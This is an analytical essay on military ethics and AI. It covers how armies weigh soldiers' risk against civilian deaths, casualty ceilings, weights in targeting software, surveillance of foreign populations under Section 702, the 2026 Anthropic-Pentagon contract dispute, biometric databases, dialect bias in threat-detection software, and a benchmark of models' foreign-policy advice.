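Even with an accurate count of the civilians near a target, a military must still decide how much danger its soldiers should accept to spare them. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO's pilots bombed from high altitude, out of range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, argues that the altitude made their bombing less accurate, so they killed more civilians than they would have by flying lower. NATO had no combat deaths. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, estimates that its air strikes killed more than a thousand civilians.

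Fairness in this sense concerns how an armed force spreads danger among its soldiers, its own country's civilians and civilians on the other side. The law requires feasible precautions but, as Luban points out, does not define how much danger to soldiers makes a precaution unfeasible. It does not rank civilians by nationality.

### Kasher and Yadlin's ranking

In 2005 Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli army's College of National Defense, and Amos Yadlin, a major general, proposed an ethical code for fighting terrorism. It ranks the people whose lives an army should try to spare. The state's own civilians come first, then foreign civilians in territory it controls, then its soldiers, and only then uninvolved foreign civilians elsewhere. The argument has five steps:

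1. A state's first duty is to defend its citizens.
2. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", in Israel often a conscript, whose life is as precious as anyone else's. The state therefore needs a compelling reason to endanger it.
3. A state is responsible for protecting everyone under its effective control, including foreigners, but not people outside its control.
4. If militants operate among civilians in a place the state does not control, the state is not responsible for that mixture.
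5. So once the army has made effective efforts to limit civilian harm there, it has no justification for endangering its soldiers to reduce the harm further.

The third step has some basis in human rights law. *When you have to shoot, shoot*, an article on combatants' right to life, notes that the UN Human Rights Committee interprets a state's duty to protect life as covering foreigners under its effective control.

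In a June 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin agreed that an army must accept burdens to spare other civilians, but denied that it must endanger its soldiers to do so. They pointed out that Israel had dropped leaflets, fired non-lethal warning shots and made more than 150,000 warning phone calls during its then-recent war in Gaza.

McMahan thinks the argument fails. If a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, it is no more precious than a foreign civilian's, so the second step cannot justify putting soldiers first. A state's duty to its soldiers also cannot give them new permissions. McMahan imagines a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to save himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her instruction does not entitle him to hurt them. If a state could grant its soldiers such a permission, Palestinian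 fighters could never claim it, however just their cause, because they have no state to grant it.

A more modest reading is that a state must not demand such a great sacrifice from its citizens for the sake of foreigners. McMahan replies that if a sacrifice is too great to demand from a country's own citizens, it is also too great to impose on other people for that country's defence. A state that could win only by imposing it on others would therefore have to accept defeat.

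### One village, four groups of civilians

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered Kasher and Yadlin with a thought experiment, which Luban summarises. Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz, a communal village, and the Israeli army has to recapture it. There are four versions, with different people inside:

- Israeli citizens.
- American Jews who came to support Israel.
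- American Jews who came to protest against Israeli policies.
- Villagers from southern Lebanon whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields after the residents escaped.

Most people would expect the soldiers to take some risks to avoid killing the Israelis. The supporters differ from the Israelis only in nationality, the protesters from the supporters only in opinion, and the Lebanese from the protesters only in nationality. If neither nationality nor opinion affects how careful a soldier should be, the army owes all four groups the same care.

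Kasher and Yadlin objected that the kibbutz is in Israel, so Israel has effective control of it in every version. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army with effective control would not have to fight its way in. Suppose, as a fifth version, that Hezbollah holds the same Lebanese villagers in a house just across the border. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would now put the soldiers' lives above the villagers', even though the army physically controls neither the kibbutz nor the house and its shells are equally dangerous in both.

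The experiment is compatible with people owing something special to their own country. Margalit and Walzer accept, for example, that the United States should provide health care for its own citizens and has no such obligation to Afghans. Luban explains that an army has a special duty to protect its own people from the enemy, but anyone who uses violence has a duty to protect innocent people from it, whatever their nationality. Similarly, a driver abroad may not drive less carefully because the pedestrians are foreigners. Soldiers may still take heroic risks for their compatriots alone, since the argument concerns only the minimum care they owe to everyone.

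Margalit and Walzer also doubted that warnings are enough. In Vietnam, American forces told civilians to leave areas before declaring them "free fire zones", but some stayed because they were old or ill, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out whether people have left, and doing so will probably put soldiers at risk.

### The moral equality of combatants

Margalit and Walzer's position draws on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight and are equally legitimate targets, whether or not their cause is just. On this view, an invading soldier who attacks only the defending army does nothing wrong by fighting, even if the invasion is a crime. Soldiers are legitimate targets because they have the capacity to injure, which civilians lack. The doctrine is also practical, because enemies can agree on who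 is a soldier even when they disagree about whose cause is just.

McMahan objects that nobody reasons like this outside war. A robber doesn't acquire a right of self-defence when a guard draws a gun to stop him. Similarly, soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have normally done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked. In this account, a person becomes a legitimate target through individual responsibility for a wrong, not membership of an army. Those who fight for an unjust cause also cannot justify the civilian deaths they cause incidentally, because an unjust aim has no moral value that could outweigh those deaths.

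McMahan's view could be dangerous in practice because it implies that some civilians who contribute to an unjust war are liable to be harmed, and nearly every army believes its own cause is just. He would therefore keep a law that treats both sides alike and forbids all intentional attacks on civilians. But the disagreement affects who should bear risk. Margalit and Walzer feared that if soldiers with a just cause are as innocent as the civilians around them, nobody could ask those soldiers to take risks for enemy civilians.

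### Why soldiers should accept more danger

McMahan rejects that inference and gives two reasons why even soldiers in a just war should usually accept extra risk. First, their role requires it, because like firefighters and lifeguards they have pledged to face danger and are paid to do so. Conscripts have the same duty if their conscription was just, though McMahan is unsure about people who enlist because they are poor. Second, killing is generally worse than letting die. A soldier who calls in an air strike to avoid a risky assault kills the civilians in the building, while one who makes the assault risks being killed by the enemy.

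How much risk soldiers should accept also depends on whom the attack is meant to help. McMahan imagines a government that holds 100 innocent people and intends to kill 50 of them at random. A foreign force can stop it in two ways. One will kill five of the prisoners, and the other will kill five neutral bystanders. The force should choose the first, because the rescue raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, whereas the bystanders gain nothing. For the same reason, NATO could fairly let the Albanians it was defending in Kosovo bear some of the risk, but it was wrong to shift nearly all the risk to civilians.

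In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends the principle that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even if none of them has lost the right to life. He argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely they were to be innocent, and that civilians are more likely to be innocent than soldiers. He also argues that civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves. These arguments mainly compare two groups of people an army might kill, so they do not directly show how much danger its own soldiers should accept. The argument from vulnerability comes closest, because soldiers have armour, training and medical support, so moving closer usually adds less to their own risk than it removes from civilians.

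In earlier work, Lazar also objects to Luban that if the duty not to harm innocent people always outweighed the duty to protect one's own, no country could defend itself, since every war kills innocent people. Luban replies that soldiers seldom have to choose between fighting and surrendering, and can often still fight at closer range and with more care.

Luban consulted ethics teachers at West Point who had served in Iraq, and all who answered thought that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. One, an army major, insisted that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable". Luban acknowledges that a few philosophically trained career officers do not represent soldiers in general.

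### Riskless war

Some critics think it can be wrong for an army to avoid risk even when no civilian suffers for it. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that soldiers may kill each other regardless of personal guilt because each side is defending itself against the other. An army that can kill from complete safety loses this justification. Its attacks resemble police work, which permits force only against people who have done something to deserve it or who pose a threat. Kahn also feared that enemies who could not reach the soldiers would attack civilians instead.

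Kahn's objection goes deeper than the complaint that a fight is unfair, which the Defense Innovation Board answered by pointing to deterrence. It challenges Margalit and Walzer in particular, because a fighter beneath a high-flying drone can do little to injure its crew. He may still be able to injure other soldiers or nearby villagers, and defending them would justify attacking him, so the objection applies fully only if he threatens nobody. It has less force against McMahan, who holds that a fighter is a legitimate target because he is responsible for a wrong, not because he endangers his attacker.

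Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former US Air Force officer, defended attacks that pose no risk to the attacker in *Moral Predators* (2010). His central principle is that nobody should order people to take potentially lethal risks that are unnecessary for achieving a good aim. A commander who has a robot that can defuse a bomb should not send a person to do it, and Strawser argued that, for the same reason, there is a duty to use drones instead of crewed aircraft.

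But Strawser's principle applies only if the cause is just and the drone does not make its operators less able to fight justly, for instance by making them worse at telling civilians from combatants. It therefore forbids wasting soldiers' lives but does not allow an army to protect them by putting civilians at greater risk.

### Weights on lives in a planning system

Luban compares the two kinds of risk using a "risk transfer ratio", which is the extra risk a tactic imposes on civilians divided by the risk it removes from soldiers. He illustrates it with Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first, in case there were civilians inside.

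In Luban's invented figures, if the soldier, Richards, gives a warning before throwing a grenade into a cellar, he has a 50 per cent chance of injury if Germans are inside. Only one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, so his overall risk is 5 per cent. If he gives no warning, any civilians inside are certain to be killed or injured. Luban puts the ratio of the civilians' risk to the soldier's at 20 to 1. It falls to 18 to 1 if we account for only nine in ten occupied cellars containing civilians. On either figure, throwing the grenade without warning seems to treat the civilians' lives as worth far less than the soldier's.

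Luban doesn't expect commanders to calculate such numbers in most real cases. Planning software that ranks attacks by a single score, however, needs a number for each kind of death. In an invented example, an army wants to destroy a rocket workshop in a town, and its system compares two plans:

| | Ground raid | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Expected soldier deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 2 | 12 |

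The system counts each civilian death as 1 and each soldier's death as *w*, and recommends the plan with the lower total. The raid scores 4*w* + 2, and the strike scores 12 whatever the value of *w*.

| Weight on a soldier's death (*w*) | Ground raid | Air strike | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | Raid |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | Raid |
| 2.5 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | Strike |

The strike becomes the better choice only if a soldier's life is given more than 2.5 times the weight of a civilian's. This threshold equals the risk transfer ratio, because the strike causes ten more civilian deaths to save four soldiers. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, divide the debate into three positions, which correspond roughly to ranges of the weight *w*. Margalit and Walzer give civilians priority, so their weight would be below 1. Luban counts all lives equally, a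 weight of 1, though he thinks military honour may require soldiers to accept more risk than that. Margalit, Walzer and Luban would therefore all order the raid. Kasher and Yadlin would set the weight above 1, but their ranking does not determine how far above, so it cannot settle this case.

If the army used a weight of 4 throughout a war, it would save 200 soldiers and kill 500 more civilians across 50 such workshops. An engineer may have set the weight as a default, and the officers who approved the strikes may never have seen it.

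Writing the weights down also lets people test them. Suppose the system counts a soldier's death as 4, a foreign civilian's as 1 and a fellow citizen's as 5. It recommends the strike if the town's residents are foreign. If the same number of the army's own citizens live there, the raid scores 26 and the strike 60, so it recommends the raid. A tester could discover this by changing only the residents' nationality, much as the Pentagon's bounty hunters changed one trait in a prompt. Margalit and Walzer's four versions of the kibbutz would make good test cases.

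Even a fair weight can lead to the wrong recommendation if the system undercounts civilians. If it misses 40 per cent of them, it will estimate 1.2 civilian deaths from the raid and 7.2 from the strike, and the weight at which its recommendation switches from the raid to the strike will fall from 2.5 to 1.5. A commander who had deliberately chosen a weight of 2 would then get a recommendation to strike, although the true figures favour the raid.

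With these weights, the software can also count the loss of soldiers twice. Armies sometimes call soldiers "assets" because losing them weakens the mission. If the software has already deducted that military loss from the value of the raid, raising *w* for the same reason counts it again. Luban objects similarly to the claim that a soldier's life matters more because the soldier is both a person and an asset. McMahan accepts that preserving soldiers can justify greater civilian harm if a just cause depends on their survival, but notes that the same would be true of harm to a country's own civilians, not only to foreigners.

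A lower score also does not make a plan lawful. Twelve civilian deaths may be excessive for one workshop, however many soldiers would die in the raid. The software also cannot recommend waiting until the town is empty unless someone has entered that plan. It would be safer to show commanders the two expected death tolls separately, along with the weight at which the recommended plan changes. They would then have to decide whether they value one soldier's life at more than two and a half civilian lives.

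### When the weapon has no crew

An uncrewed weapon seems to remove the conflict, because an army has no reason to shift risk from a machine to civilians. Suppose the army can send ground robots into the workshop, with no expected soldier deaths and five expected civilian deaths. The robots are better than the air strike at any weight, because neither plan endangers a soldier and the robots are expected to kill seven fewer civilians. The army could still prefer the strike because it is quicker, or because robots are scarce and expensive, but these are much weaker reasons than protecting soldiers for accepting the additional civilian deaths.

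A robot also has no life to defend. A soldier who sees someone reach into a coat may have to shoot or risk death, but an army can order a robot to wait and accept its loss if the person is armed. The rules for a robot should therefore be stricter than those for a frightened soldier, unless the person also threatens people nearby.

The conflict remains if soldiers would be more careful than the robots. Suppose the robots would kill three more civilians than the soldiers' raid but save four soldiers, a risk transfer ratio of 0.75. An army that counts all lives equally would send the robots, but one that gives a soldier's death half the weight of a civilian's would still send soldiers. In 2011, Luban assumed that attacks from a distance harm more civilians than close combat, with an exception only for drones with "science-fiction capabilities". Small drones that can look through a window have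 since weakened that assumption, but they may not be able to tell who is inside.

Removing the crew may also change how often a state attacks. Luban thinks President Clinton would not have intervened in Kosovo if doing so had required ground troops, because the American public would not have tolerated the casualties. Uncrewed weapons could make more humanitarian interventions possible, but they also remove a political restraint on reckless attacks.

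### Ceilings on expected civilian deaths

For years, the US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the highest number of expected civilian casualties that a commander could approve alone. According to Adams (2017), an American major, planners first estimate the civilian harm and look for ways to reduce it, then consider whether it is excessive and whether a more senior person has to decide. The cut-off value was not the legal limit, since a strike below it could still be disproportionate and one above it could be lawful.

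Defense Daily traces the idea of a ceiling to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar with four people. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that they might be civilians, and Omar drove away. US Central Command later held a conference to agree on a ceiling in advance, partly so that a commander below it could overrule such objections and strike.

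Gersten thinks the drone gave people far from the battlefield time to debate a strike, because it put no pilot in danger and sent its pictures to everyone's screens. In this case at least, removing the crew from the aircraft led to more caution, although Gersten regarded that caution as interference.

The U.S. limit on expected civilian casualties per strike was 30 in the 2003 Iraq war, but zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra in Iraq that broke the zero limit. By April 2016, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), the limit was 10 or more in parts of Ramadi and other areas of intense fighting. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the higher limit could last only hours. Heavier fighting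 may justify accepting more harm, but residents of these areas could have much less protection than people a few streets away.

The ceiling did not always restrain commanders. Gersten recalled phoning General Lloyd Austin at night for permission to risk 15 civilian deaths, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, nevertheless saw strong evidence that lower ceilings led to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but lower ceilings may not explain all of the reduction. Adams notes that the ceiling was usually very low where civilian support was a strategic priority, and commanders had other reasons to be careful in those places.

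Some officers thought a ceiling of zero was too strict. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that it went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Adams objected that the Pentagon counted wounded enemy fighters towards the limit. He gave the hypothetical example of a bomber crew that damages a weapons store but abandons a second strike because a wounded fighter is lying nearby. Delay can lead to deaths, but Deptula did not estimate how many.

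A ceiling on expected civilian deaths also depends on how accurate the estimate is. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war, said that planners relied on old census figures and that the Pentagon never checked its predictions against actual deaths. In March 2017 an American officer approved a strike on two snipers in a Mosul building. More than 100 civilians inside died when, according to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. No ceiling could have prevented these deaths, because the officer did not know the civilians were there.

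Even if civilian deaths could be estimated perfectly, a limit on deaths per strike would not limit the total. Under a limit of 10, an air force could carry out 20 strikes that each kill nine civilians, for a total of 180 deaths. If software found it ten times as many targets, it could carry out 200 such strikes and kill 1,800 civilians without exceeding the limit on any strike.

Israel also reportedly set limits on civilian deaths in strikes on suspects marked by its Lavender system. Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that armies tend to make rules about acceptable casualty ratios, and that Israel had, according to media reports, changed its rules to allow more civilian deaths in Gaza. He gave the example of a 40-apartment building that collapsed after an attack on what the army said was an observation unit on the roof.

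The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without a number, nothing forced commanders to discuss what level of civilian harm was acceptable.

In 2022 the department adopted a broader plan, with more than 100 actions over four years. According to Just Security, the plan placed specialist teams at military commands and created a centre for civilian protection. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force. These changes left fewer staff who might question a strike and reduced the need for a senior official's approval.

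The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) reviewed the results of cuts to the department's civilian-protection programme. According to The Intercept (2026), it concluded that the cuts had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately in conflict zones. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and by August a partial restoration seemed possible because of the backlash (Rose and Allam, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026).

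## Surveillance and analysis of foreign populations

A state's intelligence agencies have often spent years collecting data on the people who live near a target before its air force estimates how many civilians are there. Those people usually have much weaker legal protection against the state's surveillance than its own residents do, and a test for demographic bias would not detect the difference.

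Suppose software recommends which phone numbers an American agency should intercept, and considers only foreigners outside the United States. It treats men and women, and people of every religion and ethnic group, alike, so an audit for demographic bias would find nothing wrong. Yet it could pick a woman in Sanaa for what she says on the phone, and would never pick her cousin, a U.S. citizen in Ohio whose parents came from Yemen, for saying the same things. Anti-discrimination law covers national origin, which the cousins share. They differ in citizenship and location, and the law requires agencies to treat people differently on those grounds. The woman in Sanaa cannot vote for the officials who decide on the surveillance, will probably never learn of it, and has almost no way to challenge it.

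### The Section 702 rule

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies compel phone and internet companies to hand over foreigners' communications. The intelligence agencies' explanation, *Targeting Under FISA Section 702*, lists three conditions for each target. The person must not be a "United States person", which mainly means a citizen or permanent resident. Analysts must reasonably believe that the person is outside the country. They must also assess that the person has, or communicates, particular types of foreign intelligence information.

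Agencies cannot use Section 702 to target a Yemeni tourist visiting Ohio or an American in Sanaa. They can still collect messages that either one sends to a target, and much of the debate about the section in the United States concerns citizens whose messages are collected this way.

Under the act's traditional procedure, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 requires no such finding about individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise targeting for up to a year at a time, under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* (2023). The conditions also don't require wrongdoing, so an engineer who lawfully discusses a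 foreign ministry's missile purchases could meet all three.

US agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Section 702 was due to expire on 12 June 2026 after attempts in Congress to extend it failed. The law lets collection continue after expiry until the surveillance court's annual authorisation runs out.

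Much other collection abroad takes place under Executive Order 12333, without a court's approval. In 2022 President Biden ordered that signals intelligence be necessary and proportionate whatever the target's nationality, and created a special review court for complaints. But only people from countries that the attorney general has designated, almost all of them European, can use that court. This gives Germans, for example, at least a formal route to redress that Yemenis lack.

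### Whether the right to privacy crosses borders

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy. It requires each state to guarantee its rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". American governments have generally required both conditions, which excludes nearly everyone abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, considers either condition sufficient, so it includes people in other countries who are under a state's power or effective control.

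The American reading is closer to the treaty's wording. The drafting history also supports it, because Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, asked for the reference to territory so that the United States would not have to guarantee these rights in the lands it was then occupying. The committee objects that this reading would let a state treat people abroad in ways the treaty forbids at home.

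Surveillance is a hard case even on the committee's reading, because an agency that copies an email doesn't control its author in the way a state controls a prisoner in its jail abroad. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights addressed this by holding that the interference happens where the agency intercepts and searches the messages. Two people living outside Britain could therefore rely on the European Convention on Human Rights against British intelligence. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2020 that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from Germany's foreign intelligence service.

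Neither ruling binds the United States. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, adds that most international agreements contain a national security exception, which exempts military uses of AI. Irion, who studies data law at the University of Amsterdam, wants binding multilateral rules with a much narrower exception. Governments could still gather foreign intelligence under such rules, since the covenant prohibits only arbitrary or unlawful interference, but they would have to show that watching a particular foreigner was necessary, not merely useful.

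### What Anthropic's limit covered

The same division between domestic and foreign surveillance appeared in a 2026 dispute over a software contract. The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in military operations since 2024. In January 2026 it asked for unrestricted use "for all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

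In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow "mass domestic surveillance" but supported the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" (Amodei, 2026), so his refusal did not protect foreigners abroad. He was worried about records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

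It is less clear whom the exception did protect. Anthropic's legal complaint, as quoted by Wittes (2026) in *The Situation*, describes it as a ban on "surveillance of Americans en masse". A ban on "domestic" surveillance would cover a Yemeni student in Ohio but perhaps not an American in Sanaa, while a ban on surveillance of "Americans" would cover the American but perhaps not the student. Neither wording would cover the cousin in Sanaa.

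Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. His statement doesn't address Amodei's example, because buying the records is legal. Wittes points out that the department was already asking only for lawful uses, so Anthropic's limit must have ruled out some surveillance that the law permits. But "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law, and could include a camera that films everyone at the Pentagon's door. Wittes would limit the ban to covert bulk collection of data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, and extend it beyond communications to sources such as satellite images. His version is clearer than Anthropic's, but neither covers foreigners.

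Hegseth responded on 3 March by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The April court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) attributes that decision to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. Anthropic sued. In August a district judge, Rita Lin, ruled against the government in one case, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company. In another case, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge thought the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

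Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it. The case is about the government's power to blacklist a supplier, so it will not determine who should be safe from surveillance.

### Arguments over a domestic limit

The best reason for treating domestic surveillance as worse than foreign surveillance is that a government has more power over people at home. It can arrest, prosecute and tax them, and it can intimidate the voters and journalists who are supposed to hold it to account. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, defends the limit on domestic surveillance for this reason, warning that AI could easily become a tool of political repression. Foreigners usually have their own government between them and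 the state watching them. Foreign intelligence can also prevent wars caused by misjudgement, and a democracy that gave it up would know less than its rivals.

One argument for weaker limits on foreign surveillance is that a government has less power over people abroad than over people at home. This argument works well for a shopkeeper in Lisbon but badly for people in a war zone. The United States cannot bomb a suspect's house in Ohio, but it has bombed houses in Yemen, and intercepted calls can help it choose which ones. If surveillance is dangerous because of what a government can do with the results, the people who most need limits on it include those whom the government's forces can detain or kill, many of whom are foreigners.

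A domestic limit also protects very little if every government adopts it, because each government's residents could still be watched by all the others, and friendly agencies could exchange what they found. Irion similarly objects that such a limit repeats the division in American constitutional law and leaves the rest of the world a legitimate target. OpenAI, which took over the work, also said that its safeguards concerned surveillance of US citizens.

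Others object to any limit set by a supplier. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that the terms of war belong to those "most accountable to the American people", not to companies seeking profit. Anthropic is unelected, and a supplier that can veto lawful operations does have a kind of public power. But elected officials are accountable to Americans, so giving them the decision instead of a company doesn't add much protection for people who have no vote in the United States.

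Governments may easily get around suppliers' limits. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned every account tied to the government surveillance operations it had uncovered. One of those governments, Mali's, then ran its surveillance platform locally on other models. The Pentagon has more alternatives than Mali, so a contract clause may delay surveillance but probably won't prevent it.

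### Biometric records in Afghanistan and the West Bank

Soldiers also collect data from people they control on the ground. In Afghanistan, American forces used handheld devices to record the fingerprints, irises and faces of prisoners, job applicants and villagers. Villagers could hardly refuse when the patrol was armed. According to a 2021 report in The Intercept, the Pentagon once hoped to cover 80 per cent of the population.

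The records remained after the army that made them had left. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they captured some of the devices, though it was unclear how much of the central database the devices could access. MIT Technology Review found that the Afghan government's own American-funded systems posed a greater danger. One was a payroll database with about half a million records on soldiers and police, each containing at least 40 items of information, including relatives' names. In 2022 Human Rights Watch warned that the Taliban controlled such systems and that thousands of Afghans were at risk.

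Other data went on sale. Matthias Marx, a German security researcher, paid $68 on eBay for an American device that soldiers had last used near Kandahar in 2012. The New York Times reported that its memory card held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. These people cannot change their irises the way they could change a stolen password. Some of them were wanted, but others had apparently worked with the Americans or merely passed a checkpoint.

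In the West Bank, Israeli soldiers have used a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and match them to a database. The app then shows a colour indicating whether to detain the person or let them pass. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that units competed for prizes for taking the most pictures. In *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Amnesty International described a related system, Red Wolf, which scans faces without consent at checkpoints in Hebron and adds new ones to its database. That database contains only Palestinians, although Israeli settlers also live in the city.

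The main inequality in Red Wolf is that only Palestinians have to pass its scanner. An auditor therefore could not compare its error rates for Palestinians and Israelis. Testing could still show whether the system recognises Palestinian women less reliably than men, and a better model could close that gap, but neither would change who has to pass the scanner.

Israel has also collected Palestinians' phone calls in bulk. Irion cites reports that its military stored and analysed millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure platform. After the press revealed the project, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, but the army had reportedly already moved the data elsewhere.

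### Languages that software handles badly

A stored call is of little use until it is interpreted, and software interprets some languages much better than others. Bruun and Bo include dialect among the traits that training data can over- or under-represent. In Arabic, for example, most written text uses the standard language, while people on the phone speak dialects that vary by region.

In the 2025 benchmark MMLU-ProX, which tests language models on the same exam questions in different languages, the best models scored over 70 per cent in English but only about 40 per cent in Swahili. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap. But the exam questions were clearly written, and a noisy phone call between relatives, full of slang and private jokes, is much harder to interpret.

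In 2025, an Israeli officer told the Associated Press about a translation error that could have put people discussing payments on target lists. The Arabic word for "payment" can also mean the grip on a grenade launcher. Software once mistranslated the word, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first. An officer also found a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It was the only incriminating evidence in those files, but it was an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names.

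A hypothetical case illustrates how uneven training data affects threat analysis. A system trained on far more text in one dialect than another reads 100,000 harmless messages and 50 real threats in each dialect.

| | Well-covered dialect | Poorly covered dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages it marks as threats | 100 (0.1%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Real threats it finds | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Share of its alarms that are real | 31% | 2% |

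The software flags harmless messages in the second dialect ten times as often as those in the first, and the army also misses half of the real threats in the second dialect. Analysts could correct many of these errors, but an army with little text in a dialect probably also has few people who speak it, which limits its ability to check the software where checking is most needed.

### Which countries models advise to use force

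Language models may also treat countries differently when advising on foreign policy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models for this, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario describes a dilemma between "Actor A" and "Actor B" and offers two or three responses. In one scenario, a country has renounced a border treaty and must either accept its neighbour's refusal to reopen the matter or send troops into the disputed area.

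The researchers then filled the blanks with real countries, which produced 66,473 questions. Some scenarios fit far more pairs of countries than others. To keep those scenarios from dominating the results, they calculated how often a model chose each response within each scenario and then averaged across scenarios. The main comparison covered advice to the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and India.

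When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 advised the United States and Britain to use it more than half the time, but no model advised China, Russia or India to use it that often. Models also tended to recommend less intervention to China and Russia, although they recommended cooperation to them somewhat less often. With three options, the small Llama model chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one, while GPT-4o and Claude chose it much less often.

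Advice to hold back might spare a country a disastrous war or cost it territory, so it does not show that the models favoured China and Russia. Jensen and colleagues do not claim that there is a correct answer, and suggest that the models may have absorbed ideas about how different types of government behave.

Some of the gap could also come from the scenarios. In one example, about overthrowing a weaker government to protect business interests, the United States is the possible intervener in six of the nine country pairs, Russia in two, Britain in one and China in none. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only scenarios that all five countries shared, and got largely the same results.

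The benchmark's bigger limitation for questions of fairness is that it compares countries receiving advice, not countries that might be attacked. It doesn't measure whether a model would recommend bombing Yemen more readily than Portugal. Testers could measure this by changing only the target and keeping the adviser and the crisis the same. They would have to state each target's military strength in the scenario, because caution about attacking a nuclear power is not prejudice. If a model still advised force more often against one of two equally strong countries, the country's name would be the likely reason.

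The seven models are also old. The commercial ones were tested in December 2024, and all seven were tested only in English. The results show that this kind of bias can occur, but they are weak evidence about the models that armed forces use now.

### Better data or more privacy

The usual remedy for uneven performance is more representative data, but here it has a serious drawback. SIPRI recommends data that match the place where an armed force will use a system, including its dialects, family structures and religious minorities. Someone has to collect this information from the people there, and some of SIPRI's experts warned that surveillance is the "flipside" of better data. Many military systems also use general models built by private companies, which cannot know where an army will fight. An army could collect data on possible future war zones in peacetime, when it has little reason to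 suspect anyone there, or hastily after a war begins.

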